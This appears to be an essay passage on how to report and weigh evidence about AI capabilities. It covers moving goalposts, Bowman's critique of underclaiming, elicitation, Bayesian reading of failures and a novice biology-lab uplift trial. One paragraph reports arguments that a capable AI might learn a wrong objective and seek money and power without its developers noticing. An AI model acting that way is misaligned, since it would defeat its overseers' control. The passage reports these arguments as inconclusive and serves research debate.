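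Another way to avoid the selection is to write down predictions before anyone knows the results. With five months of 2026 left, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten of the forecasts its author had made in January. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI systems proved a run of new theorems, the author thought this forecast had clearly failed, but on a closer look found the outcome ambiguous.

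### Moving the goalposts

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* quotes Alexander's 2022 description of a cycle. A critic finds a trivial task that a new AI fails and argues that the task requires true intelligence. A larger model then does the task, and the critic makes the same argument about a slightly harder one. If critics always respond this way, no success can count against their view. Marcus admitted to having a "shtick" and said he was "guilty as charged", but said that what mattered was whether the same kinds of error were still easy to find.

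Setting a harder test is reasonable once every model passes the old one, because the old test can no longer distinguish between them. But the critic should first concede that the earlier prediction was wrong. Chollet largely did so after o3's result, and he had already said before it that solving ARC need not amount to AGI. Kambhampati's group also reported o1's gains promptly, but moved o1 into a separate class.

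ARC Prize later drew another broad conclusion from low scores. While ARC-AGI-2 was unsolved, it wrote that the uniformly poor results suggested all frontier reasoning systems "share common limitations". That was a fair inference about the systems of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol later solved most of the test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the next test, ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra beat that score within months.

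The author of a forum essay, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, tried to deal with the charge in advance. The essay lists failures such as a sliding-block puzzle, and its author says that later success on them would not be evidence of progress towards AGI. This prevents a later dispute about what was promised, but it also weakens the list as evidence. If H is the hypothesis that models are on the way to AGI, then

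P(H) = P(H | pass) × P(pass) + P(H | fail) × P(fail).

If passing would not change the probability of H, failing can't change it either. The author could answer that a later pass may be due to contamination. That is a good reason to discount a pass on those puzzles, but not on new puzzles of the same kind.

People who defend language models also change the question. Apple's claim was about models writing out the moves of a puzzle, but Lawsen answered it partly by having models write programs that print the moves.

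## How to report and weigh a failure

Before the disputes over reasoning models, Bowman (2022) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that many understatements of what language systems could do came from careless citation.

One of his examples concerns SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. In 2017 Jia and Liang fooled the best systems of the time, though not people, by automatically adding text to the passages. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. In 2020 an award-winning paper by Tal Linzen cited this result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". By then pretraining had changed the field, and XLNet, a 2019 model, scored 89 on the original questions and 69 on the same altered set.

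Bowman had no results for the models of 2020 or 2021, so he could show only that the weakness had shrunk. XLNet still lost 20 points when the text was added, and Linzen's general point, that such systems behave unpredictably on unfamiliar input, may well have applied to it too. The citation was still misleading because it left out that the systems were three years old and that newer ones lost about half as much.

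Studies of a model's weaknesses also take time to write. Bowman took a random sample of ten analysis papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which was released in autumn 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years. Ten papers is a small sample, and a similar count at a later conference that year gave a lag of two years.

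Bowman accepts that some of this delay is justified. But newer models such as DeBERTa ran with almost the same code as BERT, so researchers could have included them with little extra work. On one test of identifying what pronouns refer to, BERT did slightly worse than chance and DeBERTa scored 96%. Anyone who surveys such a literature ends up comparing new models' successes with old models' failures.

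Bowman also objects to how people used an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They held that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman finds this convincing under that definition, but one cannot predict from it how well a system translates or answers questions. One later paper cited the argument to justify a new training technique for models that still learned only from text, as if Bender and Koller had found a defect that engineers could repair.

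His remaining complaint is about test sets built only from questions that a particular model gets wrong. A model that answers 99% of all questions correctly would score zero on a set made of its own mistakes, and similar models would also do badly. A careful person could also score zero on a set of questions where they disagreed with the majority. Bowman therefore considers absolute scores on such sets meaningless as measures of ability. Marcus and Davis said much the same about the totals from their GPT-3 prompts.

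### Bowman's rule

Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make three things clear:

- what kind of model failed;
- whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models in the field;
- whether someone deliberately set up the test to trick that model or one like it.

He proposes no matching rule for successes. He argues that developers deliberately preserve successes from one generation of models to the next and try to eliminate failures. An old report of failure is therefore more likely to be out of date than an old report of success.

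The rule would have helped with some of these claims, but the Apple puzzle paper would mostly have satisfied it. The paper identified the models it tested, which were only a few months old, and its puzzles included sizes that the models solved easily. Its problems were river crossings without a solution, a token limit too small for the tallest towers, and conclusions about reasoning models in general. To catch such problems, a report also has to show that the task can be solved as set, describe how the testers tried to get the model to succeed, and state how far the claim extends beyond the cases tested.

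### Underclaiming and hype

Bowman also worries that researchers who understate what language models can do may lose credibility. For example, a company might use a language system to screen job applications, and the system might discriminate against some applicants. Researchers may hope to discourage the company by telling it that such systems do not understand language. But if the company finds that the system works well for its purposes, it has little reason to trust those researchers when they correctly report the discrimination.

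Bowman's larger concern is preparation. He expects language technology to disrupt education, medicine and law, and to make mass surveillance and disinformation more effective. He also summarises arguments that highly capable AI could be catastrophic. A system might learn the wrong objective, or seek money and power because they help with almost any objective. Its developers might not notice, since nobody can easily read a network's objective from its parameters, and its usefulness would tempt them to deploy it. Bowman calls none of these arguments conclusive. If they are right, people need to predict the relevant abilities well in advance, which is harder when the literature understates what systems can already do.

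This argument is plausible, but Bowman supports it only with reasoning and cites no documented case in which underclaiming delayed a precaution. He also grants that hype is a real problem, citing a 2018 paper that severely overstated its system's performance by claiming human parity in machine translation.

Overestimating a system can hurt people directly. Rogers and Luccioni point out that machine translation errors have already led to people being refused asylum. They also warn that researchers who repeat claims uncritically help spread narratives shaped by business interests. In *PREP-Eval*, a 2026 proposal for how to plan and report evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues write that developers have many ways to make a system look good, such as publishing only the favourable benchmarks, testing on training data, or picking the most flattering measure.

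Carro and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which evaluators file their plan before they see any results and later explain every departure from it. This would also help with reports of failure, because a sceptic can otherwise stop looking for a better prompt as soon as the model fails, while a developer can keep looking until it succeeds. Both should decide in advance how much effort to put into the search.

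Whether it is worse for a score to be too high or too low depends on the decision. A score that is too high is worse for a hospital choosing diagnostic software, while one that is too low is worse for a government that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### Why a success and a failure are unequal evidence

A tester can show that model M can make seating plans by finding one set of conditions under which it does, but to show that M cannot, the tester would have to rule out every reasonable set of conditions. One valid success therefore shows that M has the ability under the conditions of the test, though not how often it would succeed. A failure may mean that M lacks the ability, or that something else in the test caused it to fail.

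Psychologists have long dealt with this problem by distinguishing competence, what a creature knows or can do, from performance, what it does in a particular situation. Infants, for example, apparently drop their toys because they cannot yet control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* describes experiments in which infants watching puppet shows stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

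Fairer tests can also strengthen the case that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. One animal can't settle the question for a species, but Nim's failure to master grammar is much better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn a language than their failure to speak is.

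Firestone gives a comparable example for machines. Nine image-recognition networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but all nine stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Neither blurred vision nor a restricted choice of answers could explain this failure. Firestone concludes that this difference from human vision is probably deep, at least for networks of that kind.

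Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much the form of a test matters. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one version of the test, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical. In the other, they checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Both versions measure knowledge of grammar, but the first also requires the model to understand the question and reply in the right form.

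Models generally did better without the question, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. The same was true when they predicted the last word of a passage. When completing a pattern of digits, models generally did better if they chose the answer from a list instead of writing it, and the gap again tended to be wider for smaller models. Part of that gap may arise because a weak model has a better chance of guessing right from a list. On a fourth task, with puzzles that tempt the solver into a quick wrong answer, the effect of model size was not statistically significant.

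None of these models had any training after pretraining, so the size of the gaps does not carry over to the models people use in 2026. Large models can still score much lower because of the form of a test, as GPT-6 Astra did on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) compare a student who passes an exam by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from nerves. They observe that researchers often suspect language models of being like the cheat, but seldom consider that a model might be like the nervous student.

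A limit on computation can produce such a misleading failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that works on its answer in repeated internal steps before writing anything. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few steps but switched to "glow sticks" after more. A tester who allowed only a few steps would have reported a failure of common sense.

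Defenders could use this kind of explanation to excuse every failure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter analogies, in which the solver sees one string of letters change and must change another in the same way. When researchers rearranged the alphabet, models did worse, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that a rearranged alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly. Researchers can test this claim, for instance by writing each letter's position in the prompt, and if the mistakes continue, counting was not the cause.

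### Successes that mislead

Contamination, like cheating by a student, can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. The press widely covered a claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Rogers and Luccioni recount that a critic soon questioned how the testers had evaluated the result and whether the model had seen the test material in training. Carro and colleagues cite two other tests, one of common sense and one of reasoning about other people's beliefs, on which impressive scores fell substantially once researchers added proper controls.

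One valid success establishes an ability. To be valid, the model must not have seen the answer or a close copy of it, the scoring must be correct, and a lucky guess must be very unlikely. A right answer to one multiple-choice question fails the last condition, while GPT-5's correct plan of 1,729 steps on a newly generated task easily meets it.

### Getting the best from a model

A tester who wants to claim that a model cannot do something therefore has to work on elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists several techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or split up the task, give it a command line or internet access, or generate many answers and pick the best. They can also put the model inside software that guides it through repeated attempts, or have several copies criticise one another.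 The institute cites research in which such techniques improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

In its checklist, the institute asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures, try all prompting techniques that might help, and keep test answers from leaking into the method. They should also share failed attempts so that colleagues need not repeat them. The institute admits that elicitation is partly a craft, and that methods that work for one model or task often transfer poorly to others. A long, unsuccessful search for a better prompt therefore makes it more likely that the model lacks the ability, but does not prove it.

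Some of these techniques can also produce a success that a user could not repeat. If testers use the answer key to pick the best of 100 answers, they have shown only that at least one was right. A user without the key needs another way to recognise a right answer, such as the program that checks a plan.

Success after further training is especially hard to interpret, because training can teach an ability as well as reveal one. Firestone describes image networks that labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. After training on pictures in which texture gave no clue, such networks went by shape and labelled it a cat. This refutes the claim that networks of this kind cannot recognise objects by shape, but it does not show that the original networks could do so without the new training. Likewise, GPT-2 Small's success at multiplication refutes a claim about what transformers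 can learn, but it does not reveal a hidden skill in GPT-4.

How much elicitation a test needs depends on what the test is meant to find out. A plain prompt is a fair test of what ordinary users will get, and an elaborate one would exaggerate the model's usefulness to them. But a plain prompt is far too weak to test whether a skilled and patient person could use the model to do harm, so the AI Security Institute matches its elicitation techniques to the skills and resources of different kinds of attacker.

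In either case, the report has to describe the test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor write that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### Two calculations

Chance limits what a tester can infer from a run of failures, even when the test itself is sound. The 25 failed seating plans still left room for a true success rate of up to about 11%, and so does a score of zero on the Apple team's 25 answers per puzzle size. For n independent failures, the highest rate p that is still compatible with the result, at the one-sided 95% limit, is the one that makes (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5%:

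p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

More trials lower the limit slowly:

| Trials without a success | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These figures account for chance alone, not for a bad prompt or a faulty script.

A second calculation takes the quality of the test into account. Let f be the probability that a model with the ability would fail the test anyway, and assume that a model without the ability always fails. If having and lacking the ability seemed equally likely beforehand, then after a failure the probability that the model has it is

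f/(f + 1).

The numbers here are illustrative. If an able model would fail 40% of the time, a failure still leaves a 29% chance that the model has the ability. That chance drops to 5% if an able model would fail only 5% of the time. Good elicitation makes an able model less likely to fail, so a failure becomes much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The starting point matters too. Suppose that earlier models have been improving quickly, and a reader begins with odds of four to one that the new model has the ability:

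| Odds before the test | An able model fails 40% of the time | An able model fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 29% | 5% |
| Four to one in favour | 62% | 17% |

With the weaker test, this reader should still think it more likely than not that the model can do the task. Another test with different weaknesses would help. Suppose someone starts from even odds, and an able model would fail each of two unrelated tests 40% of the time. If the model fails both, the chance that it can do the task drops to 14%. Running the same test again adds much less evidence, because whatever hid the ability the first time will probably hide it again.

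The same calculation works for a success if we drop the assumption that unable models always fail. Suppose an able model passes 60% of the time, and an unable one passes 5% of the time because of contamination or luck. After a pass, the chance that the model has the ability rises from 50% to 92%. If contamination lets an unable model pass 30% of the time, the chance rises to only 67%.

Nobody knows f exactly, but a tester can look for signs that it is high. For the Tower of Hanoi, the tester could give the model a correct list of 255 moves and ask it to copy the list in the required format. If the model makes mistakes in copying, it would probably fail the puzzle even if it could work out the moves.

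### A null result from a biology laboratory

These questions matter more when a failure is reassuring. Language models do well on written tests of biological knowledge, which has raised concern that they might help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices with the practical work.

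The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and divided them at random. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

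The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned it expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

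Using the 36% in the earlier calculation gives a rough estimate of how much the null result counts against a doubling. Suppose someone starts with even odds between a doubling and no effect. The trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and it would find nothing about 95% of the time if the aid were useless. The null result therefore lowers the chance of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. The actual counts were slightly lower in the group with models, which should lower that chance somewhat further.

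Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Success rates were higher with language models in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, though these steps are not independent evidence, since a person who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The main result's interval has the same upper end but is for a different quantity.

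According to the paper's abstract, the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This is accurate if it means that the trial detected no increase, but too strong if readers take it to rule one out. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The observed rate with models was only 5.2%, so they clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. But their forecast also implies that models multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the main result does not exclude that.

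The trial also measured what novices could get from the models, which is less than the models could provide. Participants had four hours of training in using them. Two in five never uploaded an image, although they could have photographed their work and asked for advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. This is evidence against the explanation that people simply used the models too little, although those who were struggling may also have asked more questions. The models also often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials in a task that involved assembling DNA.

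Weak elicitation is part of a realistic test of how an ordinary novice would have fared in summer 2025, but such a test doesn't show what a determined person with better prompts, specialised software or a newer model could do. Hong and colleagues say that their results may be unsuitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. Someone making a safety argument can cite the trial as evidence that models that scored highly on written biology tests did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025, but not to show that the models of 2026 offer no dangerous help.

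### Rewriting a claim

In April 2025 Petrov and colleagues concluded that "current LLMs are inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning tasks". They had good evidence for a narrower statement, which might have read:

> In March and April 2025, we gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and six other reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, soon after their release. Each model attempted each problem four times, with one prompt that asked for a complete proof. Our graders gave Gemini an average of 10.1 points out of 42 and none of the other six more than 2.0. We did not test whether these models can write easier proofs. Our results do not show how well they would do with other prompts, or with a procedure that checks and revises each proof.

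This version names the models, the task and the date, and it shows how much the group did to get a good result. It would still be true today alongside later test results, such as those on MathArena. It includes no view on what the failure means, which is a weakness because many readers want to know. The group could have added that view as a separate, dated prediction, for example that no language model would score more than half marks on the 2026 olympiad. GPT-5.4 would have refuted that prediction a year later by scoring 95.2%, but the 2025 measurements would still be correct.
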